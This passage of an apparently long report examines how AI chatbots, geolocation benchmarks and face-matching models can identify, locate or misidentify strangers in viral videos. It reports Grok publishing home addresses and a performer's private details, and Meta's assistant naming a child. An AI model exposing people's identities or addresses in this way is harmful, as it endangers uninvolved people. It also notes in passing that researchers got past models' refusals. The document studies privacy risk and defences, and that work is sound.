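Grok had already repeated a wrong name a few weeks earlier. In December 2025, during an attack on a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney, a bystander wrestled a gun from one of the attackers, and video of it spread worldwide. Local news outlets named him correctly. *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, a fact-check from the European Broadcasting Union, traces a false name to a website that posed as an Australian newspaper. The site's address was registered on the day of the attack, and the site may have been made with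 AI. When users asked Grok who the man was, it gave the false name. One invented article can mislead a model that searches the web, especially in the first hours after an event, when little else has appeared.

Grok also failed at simpler tasks. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports that Grok mistook the bystander in one image for an Israeli hostage and described the genuine clip as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree. But people made a similar mistake without AI. After the media named one of the suspected attackers, users looked him up on Facebook, found another Sydney man with the same name and spread his photo, although the two look quite different, according to the EBU's fact-check.

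### Correct answers from AI models

Reports of a model supplying a correct name are rarer. The clearest is from September 2026. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a Utah mother who posted a video of herself and one of her young daughters singing in a car. She hadn't given the girl's name in that post or, she said, in any other on the account. Under the video, Meta's AI assistant suggested a question about who the child was. When the mother clicked on it, the assistant named the girl and her sister. It seems to have found the names in posts that relatives, including grandparents, had shared over several years.

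According to Tech Times UK's 'Are You F***ing Kidding Me?' (2026), the mother said the assistant also combined older and newer posts to work out where the family lived. Meta replied that its answers use only information the user can already see. It conceded that the suggested questions should not have appeared and said it had fixed the problem.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the assistant recognised the girl's face. It started from an account in the mother's name and got the rest from relatives' posts. This is what *MultiPriv* calls identity linkage, and it worked because the family had already published every piece. It is unclear what a stranger would have seen, because the mother was asking about her own family. If Meta's description is accurate, someone without access to the relatives' posts would have received less. The assistant would have far less to start from if a stranger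 uploaded a clip of an anonymous person.

Grok has similarly supplied a location. In November 2025, the founder of a US media company posted a photo of the vandalised lawn in front of his house. When another user asked where it was, Grok replied with an exact address in Florida, in a post that over a million people saw. Wilkins compared the address with street-level imagery in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* and found what seemed to be the same yard. The founder had posted the photo under his own name, so Grok may simply have looked up where he lived. It got one visible detail wrong, describing a walrus-shaped mailbox as a manatee.

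Grok could also find ordinary people's home addresses from their names. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, cites a test in which journalists gave it the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, and it returned a correct and current home address for at least ten. Grok also reportedly published an adult performer's legal name and date of birth, which she had tried to keep private and nobody had asked for. Accounts impersonating her then appeared, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*. Neither example involved identifying a face, but once any viewer of a viral clip has supplied a name, a chatbot may add an address within moments. If the name is wrong, the address will belong to an uninvolved person.

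Journalists have also tested whether AI can tell where a clip was filmed. In January 2025, 404 Media gave GeoSpy, an AI tool for geolocating outdoor photos, a still from a video of a man harassing a woman in a driverless taxi. GeoSpy correctly placed it in San Francisco, as FlowingData (2025) recounts, but the name of a local hotel was legible in the picture. That April, according to TechSpot, ChatGPT users made a game of having OpenAI's o3 model geolocate images ranging from selfies to restaurant menus. A TechRadar reporter tried it on a photo of a resort in Antigua, and the model named the right island but a bay on the opposite coast. Such answers would tell viewers roughly where to look, but not who was in the picture.

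In the documented cases where software identified an unknown adult from a picture, a face search engine made the match. The language model in the Harvard demonstration made the results quicker to use, and Meta's assistant connected posts that already carried names. No vision-language model in these cases correctly named an unknown adult from a viral clip by itself.

### What the cases leave out

Reported cases can't show how often identification succeeds, because nobody counts the attempts. If the press described 20 correct identifications in a year, viewers might have tried 40 times or 40,000. Gilbert and colleagues have a total from which to calculate a rate, but only for one trend and for videos that their search terms could find. The calculation for face matches in the previous section has the same problem, since the value of a match depends on how often the right person is in the collection,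 which is also unknown.

Face searches that return nothing also go unreported. A wrong identification usually makes the news only if the person named finds out and objects, as the New Jersey woman did, or if the right name emerges later. Some wrong names are probably never corrected, and Gilbert and colleagues point out that people in these videos are often unaware that the videos exist. Correct identifications can go unreported too, because someone who looks up a stranger's face at home may tell nobody, and a stalker would have every reason to keep quiet. It is hard to say whether more failures or more correct identifications are missing from the record.

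Even well-covered cases often lack the detail that matters most here, which is what tool, if any, viewers used to identify the person. The Inquirer names no tool for the concert couple, the executive with the hat, the football fan or the women mistaken for the baseball fan. Viewers may have used face search or a chatbot in any of these cases without mentioning it. Formal records don't supply this detail either. *Incident 1334*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the Minneapolis shooting, relies on a single news report and lists those responsible partly as "Unknown Internet sleuths".

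The tools named in reports may be the most visible ones rather than the most used. Grok appears in most of the cases of AI error. Its safeguards may be weaker than those of other chatbots, but it also replies publicly under the post in question, where journalists can see and screenshot its mistakes. If ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude gave a user the wrong name in a private conversation, only that user would know where the name had come from.

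## Tests of locating a photo or video

In controlled tests, unlike in news reports, researchers count a model's failures as well as its successes. Location suits such tests well because researchers can check each answer against the photo's coordinates and measure how far off it is.

### How models place a picture

A vision-language model works out where a picture was taken by linking details in it, such as the bus in the shop clip, to what the model learned in training. An agent can also search the web. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the details that models mention in their reasoning into twelve categories. These include roads, signs, buildings, vehicles, plants and shadows, which can indicate the hemisphere. GPT-4o most often mentioned roads, street layout, buildings and plants. Signs and written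 language were especially useful to both models and people.

The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer, so hiding a detail is a better test of whether the answer depends on that detail. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed OpenAI's o3 model a photo of a church in Suzhou, China, and it named the exact building. When they covered the steel cross, o3 could still name the city, apparently from the water and the skyline, but not the church. When a photo had several good clues, o3 could sometimes still locate it with one of them covered.

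### How researchers score the answers

The usual measure of error is the shortest distance over the Earth's surface between the guess and the true location. If the two points have latitudes $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ and longitudes $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and $r$ is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km, the distance is

$$d = 2r \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\varphi_2-\varphi_1}{2} + \cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\,\sin^2\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{2}}$$

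The cosines are there because lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a degree of longitude covers less ground in Norway than in Kenya.

The median of these distances describes a typical miss, while a few very large misses can dominate the mean. When Jay and colleagues tested models on Google Street View photos from 88 countries, OpenAI's o1 had a median error of 183 km but a mean of 681 km. Many studies also report the share of guesses within a set distance, usually 1 km for a street, 25 km for a city and 750 km for a country. That share depends on whether it counts the photos a model declined to place. A model that answers only when it sees a landmark will have a very small median error but still be little use on most photos.

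### DoxBench

Luo and colleagues built a test called DoxBench from 500 photos that they took with iPhones in six parts of California, from Sacramento to San Diego. They posed for some of the photos themselves, to imitate what people post on social media. The photos fall into three risk levels:

- **Low:** a recognisable person away from any home.
- **Medium:** a home or its immediate surroundings, with no such person.
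- **High:** a recognisable person at a home.

A home ranks higher because people keep returning to it. A separate group of 46 photos shows the surroundings mainly in reflections. The idea came from a 2019 case in which a stalker used reflections in a Japanese pop singer's eyes to help find her address.

An answer counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the true spot, the limit for "precise geolocation" in California's privacy law. For comparison, the researchers recruited 268 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. These people could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of locating photos.

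The seven reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, placed an average of 11.6% of the photos within 564 metres on the first guess and 15% within three guesses. The untrained people placed 6% within that distance. The table shows some of the individual results, with the answer rate and median error for the first guess.

| | Photos answered | Median error | Within 564 m, first guess | Within 564 m, three guesses |
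|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% | 22.0% |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.7% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 16% | 3.4 km | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Untrained people | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% | – |

GPT-4o's median error of 400 metres is based only on the 13% of photos it answered, which were probably easy ones. The columns for 564 metres include every photo, so they are a fairer measure.

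Even the best models were far better at finding the city than the street. Of o3's first guesses, 99% were in the right metropolitan area, but only 34 were in the right census block, a unit of roughly one street. Viewers of the shop clip could therefore probably learn the city from a model but would still have to find the shop.

Photos of a person in public, which most resemble a viral clip, were the easiest to locate. First-guess accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower for photos of homes with nobody in view, and another 3 points lower for photos of people at home. This may be because public places have more signs. The models scored only 3.5% on the reflections.

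Clues from other people, such as those in a comment thread, could raise accuracy further. When Luo and colleagues gave two weaker models a list of clues with each photo, accuracy rose by another 6.4 points on average on the photos for which those models had already given an answer.

The results may overstate the models' ability. California is one of the most photographed places on Earth, and the models had to answer with a US-format address, which revealed the country. But the comparison with people may understate what a crowd can do. Two million viewers are likely to include some keen amateurs, who would do much better than a random paid worker.

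### Measuring location in bits

Luo and colleagues also wanted a single number for how much a model gives away, so they defined the Geolocation Leakage and Risk Estimate, or GLARE. It uses bits, but here each bit halves the area of land where the photo could have been taken, not the number of people who could be in it:

$$\text{GLARE} = 100\left[H(R) + V\log_2\frac{A_0}{\pi\, d_{50}\,\bar d}\right]$$

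$$H(R) = -V\log_2 V-(1-V)\log_2(1-V)$$

$V$ is the share of photos that the model answers, $A_0$ is the Earth's land area (148 million km²), and $d_{50}$ and $\bar d$ are the median and mean errors in kilometres. The product $\pi d_{50} \bar d$ is the area of a circle whose radius lies between the two errors. $H(R)$ is an upper limit on what someone could learn from whether the model answers, and it never exceeds one bit. The factor of 100 only makes the scores easier to compare, and a score of 1,500 means 15 bits.

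In September 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, published newer figures for GPT-5 on part of DoxBench. It answered 86.67% of the photos, with a median error of 5.293 km and a mean of 20.323 km. The circle then covers

$$\pi \times 5.293 \times 20.323 \approx 338 \text{ km}^2,$$

and $H(R)$ comes to 0.57, so

$$\text{GLARE} \approx 100\left[0.57 + 0.8667 \times \log_2\frac{148{,}000{,}000}{338}\right] \approx 100\,[0.57 + 0.8667 \times 18.74] \approx 1{,}680.$$

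That is 16.8 bits, which sounds like a great deal. But California has about 404,000 km² of land, and

$$\log_2\frac{148{,}000{,}000}{404{,}000} \approx 8.5.$$

A program that answered "California" for every photo would supply 8.5 bits, about half of GPT-5's total. A typical answer from GPT-5 leaves an area of 338 km², nearly three times the size of the city of San Francisco.

Subtracting those 8.5 bits for California increases GPT-5's relative lead over untrained people, though. In the original test, GPT-5's first guesses scored 16.3 bits and the untrained people's guesses scored 13.1. After the subtraction, the scores are 7.8 and 4.6.

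Another weakness of GLARE is that it treats a photo as equally likely to come from any patch of land, although far more people take photos in Los Angeles than in the Mojave Desert. The mean errors in the original test also exclude outliers, so they leave out some of the worst misses.

### Newer results

Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the same photos as GPT-5. Claude answered only 70% of them, but its median error was smaller (3.1 km) and it placed 23% within 1 km, compared with 20% for GPT-5. Its GLARE score works out at about 1,470, lower than GPT-5's because it answered less often. An ordinary user would see different answer rates, because the researchers had first got past both models' refusals.

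The sample is also weak. It consists of the 150 "most fragile" photos of people at home, presumably the easiest to place. The percentages for unaltered photos are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so the number tested may have been even smaller. On the full set of such photos, the two models each placed about 19% within 1 km.

Wang and colleagues left out DoxBench's photos of people in public on the grounds that models can barely locate them, but the original DoxBench study found those photos the easiest to locate. The original finding is better supported because only that study reports results for them.

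Both models did much worse outside California. On Street View photos from 88 countries, GPT-5 placed 5% within 1 km of the true location and Claude 8%, and each placed about a fifth within 25 km. Their median errors were around 180 and 200 km.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. The best current models can probably beat the figures above, but it's hard to guess by how much. More computation alone may not help much. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, it answered more photos, but the share within 1 km went from 23% to 13% to 20%. Some photos may not contain enough information to find the street. Newer benchmarks include *ERGeoBench* (2026), which uses panoramas in the style of Street View, and *Not Where You Think* (2026), which excludes famous landmarks and direct indications of the place.

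### Why the kind of photo matters

Grainge and colleagues made the widest comparison of different kinds of photo, testing 25 models on four collections. GPT-4.1 did best on photos that resemble social media posts, placing 61% of them within 1 km. On two collections of holiday and outdoor photos from Flickr, it placed 23% and 19% within 1 km. On street views from around the world, it placed only 11.6% within 100 km.

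Grainge and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognising the places where people spend time than geography in general. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that about 85% of the social media photos contained text. A photo taken outside a café with its name on the awning is easy to locate, whether or not anybody is in it. Whether a viral clip shows a legible sign may therefore matter more than whether it comes from social media. The clip with the half-hidden logo and the price labels in the shop falls somewhere between one with a clear sign and one with no readable text.

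The gap between models was just as wide. The best open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-72B, located 36% of the social media photos to within 1 km, and the fully open Idefics located 5%.

*Mission* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a more cautious study in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, found that the accuracy of general models was "often low" in absolute terms. The researchers' own system, which has a model reason in steps, placed 28.7% of photos within 1 km and won 85.4% of its games of GeoGuessr, in which players guess where a street view comes from. It could win that often because a player only has to guess closer than the opponent, which may not be close enough to identify the street a particular shop is on.

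### What search tools add

Search tools had mixed effects in these tests, as they did for Qian and colleagues. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave o3 search and image tools and tested it on 1,000 Flickr photos. On the photos they rated difficult, the share o3 placed in the right country rose from 35.5% to 40.1%, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 45.8% to 22.6%. On moderately difficult photos, accuracy fell slightly.

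With the tools, the agent answered "unknown" less often, mostly because it gave more wrong answers. The share of difficult photos that got neither the right country nor an "unknown", and so got a wrong answer, rose from 18.7% to 37.3%, while the share placed in the right country rose only a little. For a crowd trying to identify a stranger, the extra wrong answers could outweigh the extra right ones because, unlike an "unknown", a wrong answer can send people to the wrong town.

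Luo and colleagues found a larger improvement from tools. On 50 extra photos from across the United States, o3 placed 34% (17 photos) within 564 metres with tools and 16% (8 photos) without them. They also used tools to retry photos on which o3 had failed, and the mean error fell from 169 km to 43 km. But they had chosen those photos because o3 did badly on them, so a second attempt would probably have gone better even without tools.

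The worst result came from reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures on the web. When Jay and colleagues gave GPT-4o the top ten results for each photo, the share of photos it placed in the right country fell from 80% to 4%. They attribute the drop to irrelevant search results. The size of the drop suggests that the model relied on those results over its own first guess, and a better-designed agent might avoid this.

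### Video

Nearly everything above concerns single photos. *VidTAG* (2026) describes a specialised system that estimates where each frame of a video was filmed and joins the results into a route. The research literature seems to have no tests of general vision-language models on video.

Tests with several pictures of one place are the closest substitute for tests with video. Jay and colleagues let models look around from the same spot in Street View, and by the fifth guess the mean error had fallen by 28% for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A phone camera that sweeps across a street might help similarly, but these models could choose where to look next, while viewers of a clip can see only what was filmed.

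Wang and colleagues combined answers for three photos taken near each other. The share of combined answers within 1 km of the true location was 33% for GPT-5 and 25% for Claude Opus 4.5, slightly to moderately better than with one photo. This is weak evidence, because they report using 50 sets of photos, but 33% of 50 isn't a whole number, and a newer model, GPT-5.4, combined the answers and may account for some of the improvement. In a video, forty frames of the same shop counter would also tend to repeat each other more than three separate photos do.

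### Altering a picture to mislead models

Some researchers try to protect photos by altering them before anyone posts them. The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* uses GeoCLIP, a location model that turns both photos and coordinates into lists of numbers and picks the coordinates that best match the photo. The software chooses a false location, such as Canberra, and makes many small changes to the photo that bring its numbers closer to that location's. Commercial models seem to use similar features, so changes that fool GeoCLIP often fool them too. Three raters gave the altered photos more than 4.85 out of 5 for looking natural.

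The alteration cut the share of photos of people at home that GPT-5 placed within 1 km of the true location from 19% to 2%, and the result for Claude Opus 4.5 was almost the same. It hid the city less well, since GPT-5 still placed a third of the photos within 25 km. Shrinking and compressing the altered photos, as social networks do, didn't remove the protection. Software designed to clean up such changes removed much of it, reducing GPT-5's mean error on a smaller sample from 194 km to 50 km.

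*GeoCloak* (2026) removes or replaces the clues themselves, or adds new ones that suit the scene. Blurring clues is less reliable. When Luo and colleagues did this by hand, three models still placed an average of 10.6% of the photos within 564 metres, down from 37%. A moderate amount of random noise made o3 misread the street names "Edgewood" and "Norwood" and choose the wrong location, but with more noise it relied on other clues instead of the text and partly recovered its accuracy. The most effective measure that Zhang and colleagues tried was a visible notice on the photo prohibiting geolocation, which raised the share of "unknown" answers from o3 from 33% to 94%.

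All of this protects people who post their own pictures. The person in the shop clip didn't film it, may not know it exists, and can't alter copies that two million people have already watched. The uploader has the file but little reason to protect a stranger, and may want viewers to identify the person. Video also takes longer to alter. Wang and colleagues needed about two minutes on a powerful graphics card to alter one photo. A forty-second clip at 30 frames a second has 1,200 frames, which would take around 40 hours at that speed, and one unaltered frame might be enough to reveal the location.

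Wang and colleagues suggest that platforms might automatically alter every upload with the user's consent. That would also protect strangers in the background, but it would mislead people who have good reasons to find out where a video comes from.

### Journalists and other good uses

Old footage often spreads with a new caption after a disaster or an attack, and journalists can check whether the caption is plausible by working out where the clip was filmed. Human rights investigators do the same with footage of attacks on civilians. They typically look for a candidate location, then compare the buildings, road markings and skyline in the footage with satellite or street-level images of that place. The reporter who checked Grok's Florida address against street-level imagery did this on a smaller scale.

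A model fits into that work fairly well because the comparison can catch its mistakes. If the model suggests the wrong town, a careful journalist only loses some time. Even a rough answer can be useful, since a clip filmed on a different continent from a reported flood can't show that flood. The danger is that a newsroom in a hurry will skip the comparison and publish the model's guess.

Grainge and colleagues doubt that current models suit some of the other beneficial uses, such as disaster response, urban planning and environmental monitoring, which need accurate answers for ordinary streets and landscapes. The models do worst on those images. They do better on pictures like the ones people post of their own lives, where the privacy risk is also greatest. Journalists benefit from this accuracy, however, because eyewitness footage usually comes from social media. Since a stalker and a fact-checker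 may ask the same question, it is difficult to decide whether models should decline questions about location.

### A place is not a name

None of these tests measured whether a model could identify the person in the picture. Suppose a model places the shop clip within 564 metres of its true location. A circle of that radius covers about one square kilometre, where 10,000 people might live in a dense city. Picking out one of them would take about 13 more bits of information, and the person in the jacket may not live in that area.

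If a photo shows someone at their own front door, an exact address can lead to a name through property records or a voter list. A shop or stadium doesn't belong to a single household, so its address can't be used this way. Viewers of the baseball clip knew the stadium and the date but still accused the wrong people. When a clip is filmed in public, the location mainly helps viewers work out whom to ask, such as the cashier or a regular customer, and which candidates to compare with the face or the uniform.

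## Tests of matching and recognising faces

If viewers of the shop clip have narrowed the search to a few candidates and found a photo of each, whether a model can help them depends on how well it matches faces. Matching needs no name and can in principle work for anyone. Recalling a name for a face is a different ability, and a model has it only for people whose faces and names appeared together often enough in its training data. People call both abilities "face recognition", but a model that instantly names a film star may be unable to tell whether two photos show the same shop worker.

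### Scoring a comparison

Most matching systems give each pair of images a similarity score and accept the pair as one person if the score reaches a threshold $t$. They make two kinds of error, each with its own rate:

$$\text{FMR}(t) = \frac{\text{different-person pairs scoring at least } t}{\text{all different-person pairs}}$$

$$\text{FNMR}(t) = \frac{\text{same-person pairs scoring below } t}{\text{all same-person pairs}}$$

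FMR is the false match rate, and FNMR is the false non-match rate, the share of true matches that the system misses. Raising the threshold lowers the first and raises the second. The equal error rate (EER) is the value at the threshold $t^*$ where they meet:

$$\text{EER} = \text{FMR}(t^*) = \text{FNMR}(t^*)$$

A system with an equal error rate (EER) of 10% wrongly accepts 100 of every 1,000 different-person pairs and wrongly rejects 100 of every 1,000 same-person pairs. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. The EER makes systems easy to compare, but a 10% false match rate would be useless for searching a large collection. Many studies therefore also report how many true matches a system finds at a much lower false match rate.

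### Open models against specialised ones

In October 2025, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, of the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, published results for 27 open models. Each standard set of photos supplied 6,000 pairs, half showing the same person and half showing different people. The models had to answer yes or no, so there was no threshold to adjust. The table compares the best general model, Qwen2-VL-7B, with a specialised one.

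| Photos compared | Qwen2-VL-7B correct | Specialised model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web photos | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Two front views | 93.1% | 99.99% |
| A front view and a profile | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| Web photos from different angles | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| Web photos at different ages | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| Photos 30 years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |
| Average | 81.1% | 97.3% |

Thirteen of the 27 models averaged below 54%. One scored exactly 50% on every set, the score a model would get by giving the same answer every time. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) averaged 70%, while one with 7 billion averaged 77%.

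Newer open models do better. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 200,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the set of ordinary web photos in the table's first row. Google's Gemma 4, a general model, had an EER of 1.3%, compared with 5.6% to 5.8% for three specialised models.

The specialised models' results look suspicious, though. They missed about 6% of true matches at both of the strict thresholds reported, and their EERs were nearly as high. This suggests that something went wrong with a fixed share of the images, perhaps because the software cropped the wrong face from photos of several people. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) reports a far better LFW result for AdaFace, one of the three, which missed less than 1% of true matches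 at a false match rate of 0.01%. Gemma 4 missed 21% at that rate, although this figure is uncertain because it depends on only ten false matches among 100,000 different-person pairs. LFW has also been public for years, so Gemma may have seen its photos in training.

Sony and colleagues found that general models match faces better when the image includes more than the face. When they widened the crop to include hair, ears and shoulders, one general model found 82% of true matches at a false match rate of 0.01%, up from 65%. The share found by AdaFace, a model trained on tight crops, fell from 99% to 77%. A general model may therefore be partly comparing hairstyles, which change more easily than faces and are shared by many strangers.

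The gap also widened on a larger set of tightly cropped photos of 50,000 people. At the same false match rate, the best general model found 50% of true matches and the specialised models found about 99%.

### Differences by ethnicity and gender

*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, March 2026) tested nine open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models rated how likely it was that two images showed the same person. The researchers dropped one model because it used only two different ratings.

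The first test set, IJB-C, mixes photos with video frames. FaceLLM, a model with extra training on faces, had the lowest EER at 5.1%. The three best general models had EERs between 8.5% and 11.2%, and the other four between 16% and 34%. All eight did much worse on the second set, RFW, which has equal numbers of pairs from four ethnic groups. FaceLLM's EER rose to 29%, the three best general models had EERs of about 35%, and the two weakest were close to guessing. A specialised model in the Idiap benchmark judged 98.4% of RFW pairs correctly, so the set isn't especially hard for specialised software.

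Öztürk and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of images. IJB-C has an average of 20 images or frames for each side of a comparison, and the researchers averaged the model's ratings over every pairing. RFW has fewer than four. If they are right, a video should be easier to match than a single photo, though frames from one short clip share the same lighting and camera and would help less than 20 varied images would. Even on IJB-C, no model found more than 26% of true matches at a false match rate of 0.1%.

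On IJB-C, five of the eight models had their highest equal error rate (EER) on white faces. This is unusual, because specialised systems have tended to make more errors on people with darker skin. On RFW, all eight models did worst on African faces. FaceLLM's EER was 35% on African faces and 21% on Asian faces. The RFW result is probably more reliable, because it uses 6,000 pairs per group, while the IJB-C sample had only 670 comparisons between African faces.

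These figures use a separate threshold for each group. A real system would normally use one threshold for everybody, which can make the differences larger. On RFW, the gap between the groups with the most and fewest false matches was 47.8 percentage points for FaceLLM, and the ratio between them was 4.76. The lower rate is therefore

$$\frac{0.478}{4.76 - 1} \approx 0.13,$$

and the higher one about 0.61. In one ethnic group, in other words, the model accepted most pairs of different people as the same person.

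Gender made less difference. On IJB-C, the only one of the two sets with gender labels, seven of the eight models had a higher EER for women than for men, but the gap was never more than 3.8 points, and it was 0.1 for the best general model. A small gap doesn't always mean a model is accurate, since Ovis1.5 had the most equal false match rates across ethnic groups on RFW because its answers were no better than chance for any of them.

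### Images from different kinds of camera

Phone clips are in colour, but many home security cameras, whose footage also goes viral, switch to near-infrared at night. A viewer trying to identify someone in that footage would have to compare a grey infrared face with a colour photo from the web. Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition*, tested this kind of comparison in January 2026 with 1,000 same-person and 1,000 different-person pairs for each combination of cameras.

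Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest open model on near-infrared images, had an EER of 2.9% when matching them to colour photos. The EER was 12% for short-wave infrared and 29% for thermal images, which show heat and look least like ordinary photos. A specialised model adapted to such images had EERs of 0%, 0.2% and 5.8% respectively.

Qwen3-VL-8B's equal error rate (EER) of 2.9% on near-infrared images is less impressive than it sounds. On a second near-infrared set, with 725 people instead of 51, its EER was the same, but it found only 35% of true matches at a false match rate of 1%, down from 86% on the first set. The adapted model found all the true matches in both sets. Showing Qwen one example of a true match and one of a false match beforehand raised its near-infrared EER from 2.9% to 8.8%.

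### Closed models

Most people use closed models, which outsiders can send questions to but can't download. Few face-matching studies include them. The Idiap benchmark didn't, and the cross-camera study excluded them to avoid sending faces to another company.

Sony and colleagues tested two multimodal models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-4, on 4,000 pairs of face images. In half of the pairs, both images showed the same person. GPT-4o judged 74% of the pairs correctly and Grok-4 59%. The face-recognition model AdaFace judged only 42% correctly, but the researchers had chosen pairs that were especially hard for it, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o is better in general. GPT-4o declined to score 221 pairs, which counted as errors, and judged 79% of the rest correctly.

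Grok-4 judged 91% of the same-person pairs to be matches, but also 74% of the different-person pairs. If viewers had asked it about an innocent lookalike as similar as those in this test, it would usually have confirmed their suspicion.

GPT-4o was also easily swayed by another system's verdict. In a smaller test on 200 LFW pairs, it judged every pair correctly when the question was neutral. When the researchers gave it AdaFace's score and verdict and asked it to explain them, it identified only 6 of AdaFace's 50 false matches. A commenter who has already found a face search result might well ask a model in the same way. The model's explanation can also make a wrong match more convincing. In Estrada-Real and colleagues' study, Gemma 4 gave two different people a similarity score of 0.92 out of 1 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as nearly identical.

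GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Grok-4 from 2025. Published face-matching scores for newer closed models are hard to find, although the companies may have run their own tests. *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (2026) tests GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but on matching people by the lines on their foreheads. All three did worse than a specialised model, which had an equal error rate of 8.6%. The progress from Qwen2-VL to Gemma 4 suggests that the newest closed models would beat GPT-4o at matching whole faces, but any estimate of the margin would be a guess.

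### Official tests of specialised algorithms

NIST, the US standards institute, tests algorithms that companies submit. Sony and colleagues quote its June 2025 figures for one-to-one comparisons. With visa photos, the best algorithm missed 0.07% of true matches at a false match rate of one in 10,000. With pictures from border kiosks, where people aren't posing carefully, the best algorithm missed 3.4% at a stricter rate of one in 100,000. Even the kiosk result is far better than any vision-language model's at a comparable false match rate, though the photos differ between the tests.

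NIST uses different measures for one-to-many searches. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches that miss a person who is in the collection. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for someone who isn't in the collection that still return a match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) also distinguishes "identification", where the system applies a minimum score, from "investigation", where there is no minimum and a person reviews the closest candidates. Viewers who scroll through face search results are doing something close to an investigation, but they don't have an investigator's training.

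The most recent one-to-many results come from IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a face recognition vendor. It announced in August that it ranked first in NIST's searches of police photos, the largest of which used a collection of 12 million people, and that it had cut its errors on a border test by more than 40% compared with its 2025 algorithm. The announcement gives no error rates, so it shows that the technology is still improving but not how accurate it is. NIST's collections also consist largely of official photos. Web photos are less uniform, and results on police photos don't show how often a service like PimEyes would find the person in a phone clip.

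### Why models know celebrities

A model can name a film star because its training data included thousands of captioned photos of the star. A private person may appear in only a few such photos, or none, and photos posted after training can't help.

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for celebrities' names inside vision-language models. At each layer, they identified the word that most resembled the model's internal representation of one image patch. For a pop star's face in Gemma 3, these words were irrelevant until about layer 30. The singer's name appeared by layer 34, and his band's name appeared in the last layers.

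Knowing a name also makes matching easier. Shahgir and colleagues asked models to match a face to one of four candidates, all of them East Asian men, so that sex and ethnicity couldn't help. Qwen3-VL-8B picked the right candidate 84% of the time when the faces were of celebrities it could name and 66% when they were of invented people (guessing would give 25%). All the pictures came from an image generator, so the gap for real photos may be different. But it is a reason to distrust high scores on datasets like LFW, which consists largely of people who were in the news. A model may be matching two names it has recalled, which wouldn't work for a stranger in a viral video.

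Some models can name very few people from pictures. Shahgir and colleagues showed InternVL3.5-14B four pictures each of 21 celebrities. It got all four right for only two of them, both US presidents. It named 9 of the 84 pictures correctly, said it didn't know for 10 and gave a wrong name for the other 65. The researchers had told it to reply with only a name, which encourages guessing. Still, someone trying to identify a stranger might give a model a similar instruction and get the name of an uninvolved person. Other models may be able to identify a person but decline to give the name, so a low score can reflect a company's rules as well as a lack of knowledge.

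A model can even name someone whose face is not in the picture. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tested 36 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on doctored versions of famous images. Some models still named a person whom the researchers had erased, apparently because they had memorised the original picture. The same could happen with a viral clip if it became famous enough, and a later model might then learn whatever name the captions gave the stranger, including a wrong one.

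### Blur, angle and compression

Faces in viral clips are often small, turned away or blurred by movement, and platforms compress the footage again when people repost it. The tests measure the effect of angle better than the effects of these other problems. In the Idiap benchmark, switching from ordinary web photos to pairs taken from different angles raised the error rate from 0.2% to 8% for the specialised model and from 7% to 25% for Qwen2-VL-7B, a general model. The specialised model still did about as well on the pairs taken from different angles as the general model did on the ordinary photos.

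Chen (2026) found in *Telling Is Not Seeing* that blurring a photo lowers recognition in vision-language models, as it does in people, and this probably applies to faces too. Small faces should also be harder to recognise, because a face 30 pixels wide at the back of a shop would fill only about four of an encoder's 16-pixel squares. Specialised face-recognition models would also lack detail, since they typically work with faces 112 pixels wide.

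None of these studies isolates the effect of compression. Compression tends to remove fine texture first, which probably hurts face matching more than naming celebrities, because a famous person's hair, clothes and surroundings can still identify them. Sharpening the picture with an image generator doesn't restore the lost detail, as the invented face of the masked ICE agent showed.

Estrada-Real and colleagues found that models sometimes compared the wrong faces when a photo contained several people. One model gave a high score after comparing two faces within the same photo. A clip that shows a cashier and other customers could lead to the same error.

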